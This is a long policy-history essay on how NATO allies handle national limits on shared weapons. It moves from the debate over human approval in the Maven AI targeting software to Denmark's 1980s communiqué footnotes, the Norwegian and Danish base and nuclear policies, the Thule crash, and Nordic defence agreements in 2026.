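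Countries that contribute data can restrict how NATO uses it. If a government marks an image "not for targeting", the software can attach that restriction to the file and keep the image out of targeting work. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that staff then "can't even make the mistake anymore". The restriction applies to the use of data, and Lubecke did not describe a similar one for the decision to fire.

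The two officers describe the human role differently. In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, David said that trust depends on "always maintaining the human in the loop for lethal engagement". Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", though he was explaining how to move data with less delay and may not have been referring to the decision to shoot. Both statements fit the six principles, and neither officer cited a NATO rule that settles what the human role must be.

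The question will become more practical if the task force succeeds. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that David told a Brussels conference in June 2026 that his team was working to "connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, across all the member countries. Sensors from a country with a strict threshold could then routinely feed an ally's unapproved shots. Jessica Dorsey, a Dutch academic, has criticised the speed that Maven makes possible. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026) reports that American forces used the software on a large scale during the attack on Iran and struck 5,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about 52 an hour, a pace at which approval of each target could become a formality.

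Members have responded differently to Maven. Poland signed a contract for its own forces in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The Dutch government was still evaluating the software in July, and the lower house of parliament had called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. France and Germany opted out, according to Fox and Lion, and France tested a rival command system called Arcadia in a NATO exercise.

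France and Germany's opt-outs have limits, because their officers also serve in NATO headquarters that use the Maven software. A French general at the main military headquarters received the letter confirming that Maven was ready, and the German general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre praised its use in exercises.

### What the Ankara summit changed

Allied leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, two weeks after Maven reached full capability. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), they said they were developing an "interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". NATO's (2026) published list of decisions includes over €50 billion in procurement deals, some of them for uncrewed systems, and over $40 billion for counter-drone weapons and equipment over five years. The list contains no rule on human control. NATO's November timeline includes no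 AI strategy after the 2024 revision, so the six principles remain as the allies wrote them.

The counter-drone money may matter more to the dispute than the sentence about AI models, since it will pay for defences against attacks in which officers have seconds to decide. NATO plans a marketplace of counter-drone systems that it has tested and found compatible. It could require every product sold there to have an approval setting and a log of who or what ordered each shot, which would turn two of the principles into features that a buyer could check. NATO's description of the marketplace includes no such requirement.

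The Europeans had a reason not to raise the subject. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Tallinn research institute ICDS, judges that their main unspoken aims were to avoid a public argument with the United States and to show a united alliance. It does not discuss autonomous weapons there, but a proposal on thresholds would have worked against both aims.

### The argument over vague rules

NATO's principles were vague enough for every ally to accept. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked a rule that a person must approve each target, and Germany could have blocked one that plainly allowed weapons to choose human targets unsupervised. The allies probably could not have agreed on a precise text. A common threshold might also have disappointed the cautious governments, because a compromise with the United States could have become an argument for loosening their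 own rules.

Supporters can also argue that the principles might lead to more detailed standards. The 2021 strategy describes the principles as the foundation for more detailed practices, and allies can agree on many of these without settling the threshold. For example, both governments with the interceptor battery would benefit from a common log format. After a joint operation, the cautious one could check whether its ally's battery had been on "approve" or "veto". Progress has been slow so far, judging by the certification standard.

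CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* identifies NATO's inability to enforce AI standards as a more basic weakness. It adds that each principle still needs detailed guidance, which is harder to write because members differ on ethics and threats.

American policy since 2025 shows how little the principles constrain a member that changes course. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) says European governments had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would stay within the common principles. It argues that the Trump administration then cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. Yet Washington has not had to renounce any of the principles, and a European minister who believed it had broken them would have difficulty saying which one. Trump's June memorandum, for example, requires AI systems that officials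 can monitor and correct, which fits NATO's principle of governability well.

Vagueness also postpones the disagreement until allies are fighting together. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority to use them. If a shared system strikes under one member's permissive rules, the others may have to live with the consequences of a strike they never authorised. Responsibility could fall on the state that fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network, and nobody has decided which it should be. Oktenli concedes that this is not yet a crisis.

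Oktenli wants each ally to declare its threshold in a form that software can read before it joins a shared system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold, record which one it used, and be tested on such disagreements in exercises. Maven's "not for targeting" tags suggest that declaring and recording national limits is technically possible, and allies could do both, and rehearse the conflicts, without agreeing on a common threshold. Allies would find the strictest-rule default much harder to accept, because one cautious government could slow every battery on the network during a mass drone attack. Allies with looser rules could respond by keeping their best weapons off the network.

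## Dissent in writing: Denmark's footnotes, 1982–1988

A NATO member that disagrees with a common text can have its objection printed in the document instead of blocking the text. Denmark did this repeatedly in the 1980s, mostly over nuclear weapons. A majority in parliament forced Danish ministers to make these objections, which the ministers usually did not share.

### How a resolution became a footnote

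In September 1982 Anker Jørgensen's Social Democratic government gave way to a coalition of four centre-right parties under the Conservative Poul Schlüter. The coalition never had a majority, and after the 1984 election it held 78 of the 179 seats in the Folketing, the Danish parliament. The ten Radicals kept it in office by supporting its economic policy, but they voted on nuclear weapons with the Social Democrats and two parties further left, the Socialist People's Party and the Left Socialists. Danes called these four parties, which had 92 seats between them, the "alternative majority".

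The process usually began when opposition members put a formal question to a minister, which opened a debate lasting a couple of hours. No committee examined the issue, and members often drafted resolutions on the spot. Parliament then voted on a short text telling the government what position to take. Petersen explains that the constitution obliged ministers to respect such a resolution even if they had voted against it. Some critics replied that the constitution leaves foreign policy to the government and that the majority was violating it.

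Schlüter could have resigned or called an election, but he chose to "live with" the resolutions because he wanted to stay in power and carry out his budget cuts. His foreign or defence minister then asked for a Danish reservation in the communiqué of the next NATO meeting. The other governments could easily accept this because it left their text intact. In the Brussels declaration of December 1983, NATO added this note under the paragraph on new American missiles: "Denmark and Greece reserve their positions on this paragraph".

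Danish ministers told the allies what they personally thought and interpreted these resolutions more or less as they saw fit. They knew that the alternative majority could not agree to bring them down and could not have formed a government itself. Allied ministers could therefore listen to a Danish minister who supported the missiles and then read a Danish reservation about them.

The alternative majority in parliament formed mainly on nuclear policy. The governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Radicals all backed NATO membership, and most of them also agreed on the defence budget.

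### How many resolutions and how many footnotes

Petersen, writing before the policy had ended, counted about twenty resolutions and thought that most had passed against the votes of the governing parties. The historian Rasmus Mariager later covered the whole period in *Den brede enigheds ophør* ("The end of broad agreement"). He counted just under thirty resolutions and found that the governing parties had voted against only eight. They abstained on about half, generally while making clear that they disagreed, and six were conventional enough to win broad support.

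Social Democratic drafts were usually milder than those of the parties to their left, and the Social Democrats often proposed them to keep the stronger versions from passing. The minutes of their parliamentary group show this for the December 1982 resolution, the first after the change of government. The party had learned that the two left-wing parties had a text ready. It partly agreed with the text but did not want to vote for a proposal from opponents of NATO membership, so it wrote its own.

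The most careful count of the footnotes is in Mariager's *Ostpolitikkens anden fase* ("The second phase of Ostpolitik"). He found 107 reservations by five countries in the 72 ministerial communiqués that NATO issued from 1980 to 1989. He counted every reservation in a communiqué separately, whether it was printed in the main text or at the foot of the page.

| Ally | Reservations | Years | Main subject or reason |
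|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 64 | 1982–88 | Sanctions over Poland, nuclear policy, distance from Washington |
| Denmark | 23 | 1982–86 | Intermediate-range missiles, later missile defence in space |
| Spain | 16 | 1982–85 | A new government's review of NATO membership |
| France | 3 | 1986, 1987, 1989 | In 1987, that it was not bound by the missile decision |
| Norway | 1 | 1986 | Missile defence in space |

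Denmark, which gave the practice its name, entered about a fifth of the footnotes. Its first came in March 1982, before Schlüter took office, when NATO's Nuclear Planning Group met in Colorado and rejected a Soviet proposal on missiles in Europe. Jørgensen had expressed some sympathy for the proposal, and his defence minister, Poul Søgaard, reserved Denmark's position, saying that the subject belonged to foreign ministers. The other 22 came under Schlüter, none after 1986, although parliament went on passing resolutions until 1988.

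### The missiles and the 48 million kroner

In December 1979 NATO had decided to place 572 American nuclear missiles in western Europe unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Jørgensen's government proposed a six-month delay before going along with the decision. Denmark would host none of the missiles, but it would help pay for their bases through NATO's infrastructure programme. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the programme's cost, regardless of what was built or where.

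Denmark's share of the missile works was about 75 million kroner. In the summer of 1982 Jørgensen's government still thought it was bound to pay, as a Left Socialist member later reminded parliament. By mid-October, a few weeks after losing office, Jørgensen wanted to suspend the payments, and in November he said on television that Denmark should not contribute a single krone. On 7 December parliament passed a text that called for suspending future appropriations for the missiles, though only the Social Democrats voted for it. Denmark was the first NATO country to take such a step, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Denmark freezes its aid for basing US missiles* (1982).

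Jørgensen's party, the Social Democrats, let only one part of the funding go ahead, the 26.7 million kroner that Søgaard had already committed to NATO without asking parliament. This left about 48 million kroner in dispute, roughly a twentieth of what Denmark was due to pay into the programme over five years.

Folketinget (1984), the parliamentary record for 10 May 1984, shows how hard it was to keep Danish money from reaching the missiles indirectly. Albrechtsen, a Left Socialist, argued that if Denmark paid its full contribution, NATO could spend the Danish money on an Italian airport and let Italy spend more of its own on missile bases. Thoft, of the Socialist People's Party, complained that the government sent NATO a large bag of money each quarter with a tiny label forbidding its use for the missiles.

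The defence minister, Hans Engell, replied that officials had entered a Danish reservation against every new authorisation for missile works since December 1982, and that the 950 million Denmark was paying did not include the 48 million. Albrechtsen thought it was included and that the correct total was 902 million. Seventeen months after the resolution, parliament still disagreed about whether the government was carrying it out.

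The Social Democrats saw another way that Danish money might end up funding the missiles. NATO was planning a command and information system at Karup in Denmark. The alliance normally paid 75 per cent of the cost of such projects and the host country 25 per cent, but the Danish government had suggested a 60–40 split. Knud Damgaard, the Social Democrats' spokesman, calculated that this would save NATO's programme about 49 million kroner, almost exactly the disputed 48 million. The programme could then spend the savings on missiles "by the back door". He proposed taking the 48 million out of the programme and keeping it in the Danish defence budget for a purely Danish project. The Radicals objected that this amounted to extra money for the armed forces.

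Engell warned that no ally had ever withheld money it had promised to the programme, which rested on mutual solidarity. Other members paid for installations in Denmark and might ask why they should continue. Damgaard thought the warning was greatly exaggerated. The only public sign of American concern he knew of was a radio report that Washington feared the decision might push the Netherlands towards refusing its own missiles. He said the Social Democrats would be delighted if it did. A spokeswoman for the governing parties expected Damgaard's resolution to pass, and Petersen confirms that the majority did stop the Danish contributions to the missile sites.

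None of this delayed the missiles. At the end of 1983 NATO announced that "the Allies concerned are going forward", wording that already excused the others. A later communiqué repeated that deployment would continue as scheduled, and Denmark reserved its position on that part. Camre, the Social Democrats' own finance spokesman, told a newspaper on the day of the 1984 debate that withholding the money was more a symbolic act than one that would really affect the deployment.

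### Norway's single footnote and Greece's sixty-four

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, partly in space. Most parties in Denmark and Norway disliked it because they feared a new arms race. According to *Danish and Norwegian Responses to SDI* (2022), they disagreed mainly about how to express their dislike. The centre-right governments preferred quiet scepticism, which they thought would have more influence on Washington. The social democratic parties wanted to oppose SDI openly. They did not expect to change American policy either, but thought it important to record their disapproval.

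Denmark and Norway both dissented in May 1986, when NATO's defence ministers expressed strong support for the American position in arms talks, including the part on "defence and space systems". NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1986) ends with three sentences in which Greece, Norway and Denmark reserve their positions. Norway's reservation covers only space defence, while Denmark's and Greece's also cover the intermediate-range missiles. None of the three gives a reason. Schlüter's ministers were acting on a resolution of the Danish parliament, whereas the Norwegian reservation expressed the new Labour government's own view.

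Like Denmark, Norway had a potential majority to the left of its Conservative government, made up of Labour, the Socialist Left and rebels from the centre parties (Schmidt 2018, *Socialdemokratiet, Arbeiderpartiet og INF-spørgsmålet 1979-83*). The two countries' social democrats also discussed the missiles in the same international working group. But the Norwegian parties never acted as a majority, and in 1984 the Conservatives and Labour reached a compromise on security policy. The Danish Social Democrats tried to copy it that year and failed. Despite similar opinions, Denmark made 23 reservations and Norway made one, largely because their parliaments worked differently.

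West Germany's Social Democrats did more than any other party to develop the ideas behind the Danish policy, yet West Germany never entered a reservation. The party governed until 1982, but its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was close to NATO's line. By the time critics of that line prevailed within the party, it was in opposition and could not outvote Helmut Kohl's government.

Greece's reservations expressed its government's own policy. The first six concerned Poland, where the army had imposed martial law in December 1981. When NATO called in January 1982 for consequences, including economic sanctions against the Soviet Union, the Greek delegation reserved its position on the paragraphs that called for them. According to Mariager, Prime Minister Andreas Papandreou had to balance Greece's need for NATO's protection against the distrust of Reagan in his party and among many Greek voters. Pedaliu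 (2016), in *Footnotes as an expression of distrust?*, adds that Greece and Denmark had both lost confidence in NATO's ability and willingness to protect their national interests, and that anti-Americanism was politically convenient for their governments.

Spain joined NATO in May 1982 and elected a Socialist government that autumn. Until 1985, it reserved its position on eleven entire communiqués while it reviewed whether to take part in the alliance. A footnote could mean that a government was undecided, that it opposed a policy, or that its parliament did, and readers could not always tell which.

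### What changed and what did not

The footnotes did not change who controlled the missiles, where they were based or when they could be fired. Juntunen, in *We Just Got to Keep Harping On About It*, follows the political scientist Anders Wivel in calling their effect on NATO policy "mostly performative". Pedaliu also concludes that they could not prevent particular decisions. Juntunen notes, however, that historians widely agree that anti-nuclear campaigns in Europe and America influenced the wording and timing of NATO's decisions. The Danish resolutions were part of that wider pressure, but no one has identified a change that resulted from them in particular.

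The reservations did not last. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to abolish the missiles that had been the reservations' main target. The next spring a Danish resolution on visiting warships led Schlüter to call an election, after which the Radicals changed sides and the alternative majority stopped working. A British minister told the House of Commons that by May 1989 Denmark, Greece and Norway had all agreed to a Nuclear Planning Group communiqué that favoured keeping nuclear forces up to date where necessary (Hansard, 1989). Denmark stopped repeating its reservation without having to withdraw anything.

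Denmark's military ties with its allies grew closer during the same years. In 1982 it accepted NATO's plan for rapid reinforcement, under which about seven squadrons of American and British aircraft and a British infantry brigade would come to its defence in a crisis. The allies stored ammunition and fuel in Denmark in advance but not heavy equipment, probably because left-wing Social Democrats had objected in 1981 and 1982. Petersen thinks the lack of stored heavy equipment is probably why Denmark received fewer and less secure promises than Norway, and those weaker promises came before most of the footnotes.

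The quarrel indirectly affected Danish forces. In 1984 the governing parties and the Social Democrats quickly concluded a new three-year defence agreement while still fighting over the missiles. The Social Democrats wanted to show that they remained loyal to NATO. The government feared that the alternative majority might otherwise turn against the defence budget, so it conceded more, accepting a budget without real growth and the start of a phase-out of frigates and submarines. This agreement did more military damage than any communiqué.

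Allied criticism of Denmark began before the footnotes, which makes it harder to attribute to them. The American diplomat Lawrence Eagleburger complained twice in person to Denmark's ambassador, who reported unusual scepticism in Washington in May 1982, four months before Schlüter came to power. Jørgensen's habit of comparing Poland with Turkey and El Salvador annoyed the Americans most. *Forspil til fodnoter* ("Prelude to footnotes") also mentions Denmark's refusal to join the boycott after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, its repeated breaches of NATO's consultation procedures, and its small defence budget. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Uneasy Over Danish Bid to Bolster Ban on Visiting A-Armed Ships* reported on Denmark's reputation as an unreliable ally, citing defence spending of 2.2 per cent of national product.

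The best evidence on influence comes from a NATO meeting at which Denmark avoided a footnote. Petersen returned to the subject in 2012 and found the minutes of a parliamentary committee from April 1985, in which Schlüter explained this recent decision. He said that a footnote would have been an admission of defeat, and that doing without one had allowed Denmark to influence the wording of the communiqué. Schlüter had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the other allies have less reason to adjust a sentence for a government that will reserve its position on it anyway.

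### Tactics, conviction or Soviet influence

Danish historians have argued for decades about why the Social Democrats did this. Ellemann-Jensen, Schlüter's foreign minister, then saw it as an attempt to annoy the government. The tone was often personal, and he called the party's security spokesman, Lasse Budtz, Jørgensen's guide dog. There is good evidence of party tactics. In 1983 the Social Democrats tried to remove Ellemann-Jensen with a vote of no confidence, but failed because the Radicals and one Social Democrat voted against it. They refused money that they had been prepared to pay when in office, and began to vote against the state budget, which the old parties had customarily passed together. One Social Democratic member later admitted voting for the resolutions out of opportunism.

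Mariager accepts all this and still thinks that the leading figures "meant what they said". He compared the party's resolutions with the discussions of the Socialist International, of a disarmament commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, and of Scandilux, the Danes' working group with the Norwegians, Belgians, Dutch and Luxembourgers, and found considerable overlap. The West German Social Democrats Willy Brandt and Egon Bahr, who hoped to change the communist states by dealing with them instead of isolating them, were behind much of it. Mariager says he has shown that this influence is likely but has not proved it. Schmidt used the Danish party's own notes of the Scandilux meetings and found a clear link between the meetings and what both the Danish and the Norwegian party did in parliament.

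The timing supports both explanations. Tactics cannot explain why Jørgensen publicly worried about nuclear weapons in 1978, why his government tried to delay the missile decision in 1979, or why his own minister entered the first Danish footnote. But the sudden change on the 48 million kroner came within weeks of when his government lost power, which conviction alone does not explain very well. Petersen's judgement that opposition "accelerated rather than initiated" the change fits these facts better than either explanation alone.

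Mariager also disputes that only the Social Democrats changed position. He argues that the Liberals changed about as much in the other direction, and that the Conservatives at least changed how they talked about the alliance. According to Petersen, the historian Poul Villaume goes further and attributes the Social Democratic opposition chiefly to Ellemann-Jensen's determination to put Denmark at the core of NATO. Villaume also describes the policy as a string of improvised compromises.

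Another charge is that the Eastern bloc steered the Social Democrats. After an official report on Greenland in the Cold War appeared in 1997, Ellemann-Jensen demanded another on the Warsaw Pact's plans to use nuclear weapons against Denmark and on which Danish politicians had been in contact with the East. The new Liberal leader, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, repeated the demand in 1998 and 1999. In 2001 a Social Democratic government partly gave way and commissioned an official history of Denmark in the Cold War. The centre-right parties still criticised its remit, and when they came to power late that year they widened it, with a focus on the footnote years and contacts with the East. The Danish Institute for International Studies published the history in four volumes in 2005. It took a fairly balanced view of the footnotes and concluded that the communist states had not managed to bring about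 real changes on central questions in Danish politics. The governing parties dismissed the work as "preliminary" and entrusted another to Professor Bent Jensen, one of its main critics.

Jensen argues in a 2014 book that Eastern pressure and inducements very probably contributed to the party's shift. Mariager, who worked on the official inquiry, replies that Jensen shows only that the party moved in a direction the Soviet Union wanted, without connecting the move to Soviet efforts. Denmark's security service suspected the same influence in the 1980s but could not substantiate it. Three investigations, using partly different archives, have not proven the case.

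Petersen has his own objection to the inquiry. He reads its main explanation as secret US pressure on the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, together with alarming episodes such as a NATO exercise in autumn 1983. He argues that the Danish opposition did not know about these things, so they can hardly have motivated it.

How much the dissent damaged the alliance depends largely on what one measures. Petersen wrote in 1987 that Denmark could no longer be called a loyal ally, since its official line opposed NATO on questions central to cohesion. He also noted that strictly military cooperation had increased and that the government had softened the resolutions when carrying them out. Measured only by delayed deployments or gaps in joint plans, the harm was small and amounted to a shortfall of 48 million kroner in a common fund.

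### A footnote to a NATO text on autonomous weapons

No ally is publicly known to have recorded a reservation to NATO's 2021 and 2024 AI strategies or its 2022 autonomy plan. One may still exist, because NATO has published these documents only in summary and a government can record its objection somewhere less visible. In October 1986, for example, NATO printed Denmark's reservation in the Nuclear Planning Group's communiqué but said of Greece only that it had expressed its views "in a statement included in the minutes". The group has since stopped publishing communiqués, and Walberque's *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* dates the last one to June 2007.

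The more likely reason for the silence is that the AI principles are too general to object to, whereas Denmark reserved its position on specific measures, such as placing missiles in Europe. Members might object if NATO adopted a specific measure on autonomous weapons, such as a doctrine allowing interceptors to fire without approval during a mass drone attack, or a common fund to buy such interceptors.

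If it did, Belgium, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, could copy the Danish wording of 1986 and reserve its position on the paragraph about interceptors. That would show its parliament and the diplomats in Geneva that it had not accepted the practice, which has some value because NATO treats silence as consent. But the reservation alone would give allies no instructions to follow. An American battery beside a Belgian radar would keep firing as before, and its commander would not know whether the Belgian data could still be used.

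A more useful footnote would name the limit. For example, it could require Belgian crews to approve each target and bar the use of Belgian radar data to guide a shot that nobody has approved. Planners could then work around the restriction before a crisis instead of discovering it during one. Allies would probably resist this more than they resisted Denmark, since it might leave a real gap in the defences. An adversary could also learn from it which part of the line reacts more slowly, which is a good reason to classify the details. The government would then lose some of the public credit that made footnotes attractive to Danish politicians.

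Belgium would also have to follow its own footnote. Denmark had no nuclear weapons and could condemn the missiles without changing anything its soldiers did, whereas most allies are likely to own some autonomous air defences or supply data to another ally's. A government that signed such a reservation but kept its radar connected to one of these systems would soon have to explain the contradiction.

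The argument over the 48 million kroner would return over sensor data. Thoft mocked the little label on the bag of money because nobody could trace a krone once NATO had it. Data is easier to label, and NATO's Maven software can already keep an image marked "not for targeting" out of targeting work. The label is less dependable once software has merged Belgian, Dutch and American tracks of an incoming drone into one. Belgium could ask NATO to record which sensors contributed to each merged track, so that it could check whether the allies respected its limit. Without that record, it would face the choice the Radicals put to the Danish parliament in 1984, and could be certain its limit was respected only by withholding its contribution altogether.

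## Limits on territory: the base policies of Norway and Denmark

The Danish footnotes did not remove the missiles, but a government has more power over weapons that an ally wants to keep on its soil, because it can refuse to let them in. Norway and Denmark joined NATO in 1949 without accepting foreign bases in their home countries, and from 1957 both also refused nuclear weapons in peacetime. Norway stated its limits publicly and spent decades working out how allies could still come to its defence. Denmark's prime minister, however, quietly let the United States bring nuclear weapons into Greenland, an arrangement that ended after an American bomber crashed there.

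### The promise of 1949

In January 1949, while Norway was deciding whether to join the planned Atlantic pact, the Soviet Union sent it a note asking about its intentions. *Reply to Russia* (Otago Daily Times, 1949) carried the answer on 3 February. Norway said it would not join any agreement that obliged it to open bases to foreign powers, as long as nobody attacked it or threatened to. Moscow wrote again two days later and suggested a non-aggression pact.

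The American ambassador, Bay, cabled Norway's second reply to Washington in early March. The government declined the pact because both countries had already promised in the UN Charter not to attack each other. It repeated "most categorically" that it would not grant bases to foreign forces unless Norway was attacked or threatened with attack. The decision on whether such a threat existed rested "solely with Norwegian Government", which would act on facts, never on "loose and provocatory rumors".

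That last point gave the promise much of its value. The Soviet Union could not claim that Norway had broken its word by preparing for a real threat, and an ally that wanted a base could not declare that such a threat existed. The limit was not in any treaty, so Norway could lift it without anyone's permission.

The promise also helped get Norway into NATO. Most of the governing Labour Party's members of parliament at first opposed joining. Eriksen and Pharo (1993), in *Norway and the early cold war*, conclude that the government would not have applied if the allies had demanded bases. In 1949 the Americans and British did not want bases there and could not have defended them.

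That changed after the Korean War broke out in 1950. Norwegian officers and the American and British military pressed hard for a new policy, mainly because they wanted NATO air bases in Norway. Most Norwegian politicians refused. In *Norway and NATO at 50*, Lodgaard (1999) argues that the limits never caused severe tension because the allies had no specific plans to do what Norway prohibited. That argument fits 1949 better than the early 1950s, when Norway was denying its allies the air bases they wanted.

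### Exercises in the north and a stockpile in the middle

Norway's defence minister, Jens Christian Hauge, told his British counterpart in the spring of 1949 that he regarded northern Norway as a buffer zone and wanted no allied military activity there. In January 1951 the cabinet banned NATO manoeuvres and allied ships and aircraft from Norwegian territory and waters east of the 24th meridian, a line about 350 kilometres from the Soviet border. It also capped the number of allied units that could visit Norway at one time and required advance clearance for every flight over the country.

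In 1957 Norway refused to host the shorter-range nuclear weapons that the United States was deploying across Europe. By the end of the 1960s there were about 7,000 American nuclear weapons in western Europe and none in Norway, according to the University of Oslo's *Norway's relationship with Russia*.

These limits made northern Norway harder to defend. In peacetime Norway kept fewer than 6,000 troops there, facing two Soviet divisions of about 24,000 across the border on the Kola Peninsula. It could mobilise twelve brigades but planned to send only two north at first. Norway therefore depended on allied soldiers, who would have to cross the Atlantic or the North Sea after a crisis had begun.

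In January 1981 Norway agreed to store weapons and supplies for a brigade of US Marines, who could fly in later and collect them. Critics in the Labour Party feared that this would amount to a foreign base and might bring in nuclear weapons. The government compromised by putting the depots in Trøndelag, in the middle of the country, although the most likely invasion route was in the north. It also refused to store equipment for the A-6 Intruder, an attack aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs, and the Americans agreed to substitute the A-4 Skyhawk in a non-nuclear role.

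The head of the Marine Corps was not entirely convinced that Trøndelag was the right place. Norway promised to move the Marines north by sea if necessary, and to store another brigade's worth of equipment in the north for its own troops. It paid to close much of the gap its limits had created. Denmark, which stored no heavy equipment, had to accept weaker promises of help.

Lodgaard describes another adjustment, in which the allies trained Norwegians to replace US citizens as skilled operators of American military technology. Lodgaard counts this as a way around the restraints, but it also benefited Norway, because the people who ran the equipment answered to Oslo.

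### Holst's account of deterrence and reassurance

Johan Jørgen Holst, a political scientist who later became Norway's defence minister and then foreign minister, supplied the theory for these policies in 1967, when most of them already existed. Norway deterred the Soviet Union by belonging to NATO and preparing to receive American help, and reassured it by showing that the alliance would not use Norway to launch an attack. A Soviet commander who believed this had less reason to strike first or move more troops to the border.

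Norway's 1949 promise not to host allied bases applied only while it was not attacked or threatened, so if Moscow threatened Norway, it risked bringing about the bases it wanted to prevent. Holst thought the government had deliberately left "threats of attack" vague so that Soviet planners could never be sure how far they could go. The limits also gave Norway some control in a crisis. It could, for example, first admit transport aircraft and then units equipped only for air defence, instead of a large force that might alarm Moscow.

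It is hard to show that the Soviet Union was reassured. The researcher Julie Wilhelmsen, quoted in the University of Oslo's article, warned in 2022 that Russia does not necessarily see Norway's policy as Norway intends it. James Cameron, a historian at the university, suggests that reassurance mattered just as much for winning consent at home to stronger defences. The Marine stockpile fits his view, since the concessions on location and aircraft addressed Norwegian criticism as much as Soviet criticism.

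Holst's balance failed in 1981. In a New Year's speech, Prime Minister Odvar Nordli supported a Nordic nuclear-weapon-free zone, which Finland had long promoted. US Secretary of State Alexander Haig angrily told Norway's foreign minister that he could not recommend sending troops to defend the country if it joined such a zone. By August Holst was advising his government to postpone the zone.

Washington had tolerated Norway's refusal of nuclear weapons for more than twenty years, but Norway could drop that refusal in a crisis. A nuclear-weapon-free zone, by contrast, might have held in wartime too and cast doubt on NATO's plans to use nuclear weapons in Norway's defence. A permanent ban would also have removed the threat Holst had built into the policy, since Moscow would no longer have had to fear that its bad behaviour would lead Norway to admit the weapons.

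### Denmark's exception in Greenland

Denmark followed Norway's policy on foreign troops in practice but did not declare it as explicitly. In 1957 it told NATO that it would not accept nuclear weapons on Danish territory "under the present circumstances", which ministers later explained as "in peacetime". Greenland was also Danish territory, but the United States had bases there under a 1951 defence agreement, including Thule in the far north-west.

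On 13 November 1957 the American ambassador, Val Peterson, called on Prime Minister H. C. Hansen. The United States believed that the 1951 agreement already entitled it to store nuclear weapons at Thule, so Peterson asked whether Denmark wished to be told before any weapons arrived, rather than asking for permission. Five days later Hansen handed over a written statement. According to the U.S. State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, he called it informal, personal and highly secret, with one copy for each side. Hansen did not comment on the American interpretation of the agreement.

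Washington took this as consent. At the NATO summit in Paris that December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thanked Hansen for the "helpful arrangements" in Greenland, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Denmark FOIA Documents*. The first nuclear weapons reached Thule in February 1958, and the United States kept some there until 1965.

Hansen's answer kept the question from parliament and the voters, who believed that Denmark had no nuclear weapons anywhere. If he had asked to be told, later Danish governments would at least have known how many weapons there were and when they arrived and left.

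The bombers raised the same problem. In the 1960s, American B-52s carrying nuclear weapons regularly flew over Greenland so that some bombers would survive a surprise attack. The United States did not inform Denmark about the flights, but Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* notes that Danish officials knew about frequent B-52 traffic and about emergency landings at Thule by bombers that were presumably armed. Danish ministers repeatedly said that the Americans knew Denmark's policy and that there was no reason to think they were violating it.

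### The crash at Thule

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium for miles, though there was no nuclear explosion. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025), the crash "exposed contradictions" in Denmark's no-nuclear policy. The government could no longer tell Danes that it had no reason to suspect violations of the policy.

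Danish and American officials disagreed about what Denmark had agreed to. The Danes maintained that their ban covered the whole kingdom, while the Americans reminded them of the 1951 agreement and Hansen's piece of paper. Four months of negotiations followed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the origins of the dispute. On 8 February the Danish parliament passed a resolution against storing nuclear weapons in Greenland or flying them over it. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Note* warned that the demand might spread to Iceland, where popular pressure could force the government to seek a formal agreement too.

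On 31 May the two governments exchanged notes that became part of the 1951 agreement. *Note From the Danish Ambassador (Ronne) to Secretary of State Rusk* confirmed this for Denmark. A Danish statement, quoted in another editorial note from the U.S. State Department, called the exchange an "assurance under international law" that the United States would respect Danish policy in Greenland. Denmark had turned a policy that the United States could read in two ways into a written commitment between the two governments.

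The agreement probably restrained the United States less than it appears. The last nuclear weapons had left Thule three years earlier, and the US Air Force stopped its airborne alert flights with nuclear bombs soon after the crash, for reasons that went well beyond Denmark. Still, the notes bound later American governments, which might have wanted to resume either practice. Denmark continued to rely on the Americans' word that they were complying.

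Danish newspapers exposed the overflights in the early 1990s, and an official Danish report in 1995 blamed Hansen for tacitly approving them. Nukestrat's *Denmark's Thulegate* reports that Foreign Minister Niels Helveg Petersen, after meeting the American defence secretary, assured the press that nobody had ever deployed nuclear weapons on the ground. A few days later, the US government informed him by letter that the weapons had been at Thule on two occasions. Because Hansen had chosen as prime minister not to ask about the weapons, a Danish foreign minister was still wrong about his own country's territory 37 years after the first bombs arrived.

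### Four Nordic answers in 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested the condition in these policies more than anything since the Cold War. Norway has loosened its limit on foreign forces but kept its limit on nuclear weapons. A 2021 agreement lets the United States use "agreed areas" on Norwegian soil for exercises, storage and other military purposes. In February 2024 the two governments signed an amendment adding eight more, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway and USA agree on additional agreed facilities and areas* (2024). Norway's parliament then voted to give American forces unimpeded access to them, High North News reported. Norway's intelligence service had recommended keeping up with Sweden and Finland, while critics worried about tension in the north. Finland's agreement with the United States covers 15 locations, five of them in Lapland, according to The Barents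 Observer (2024).

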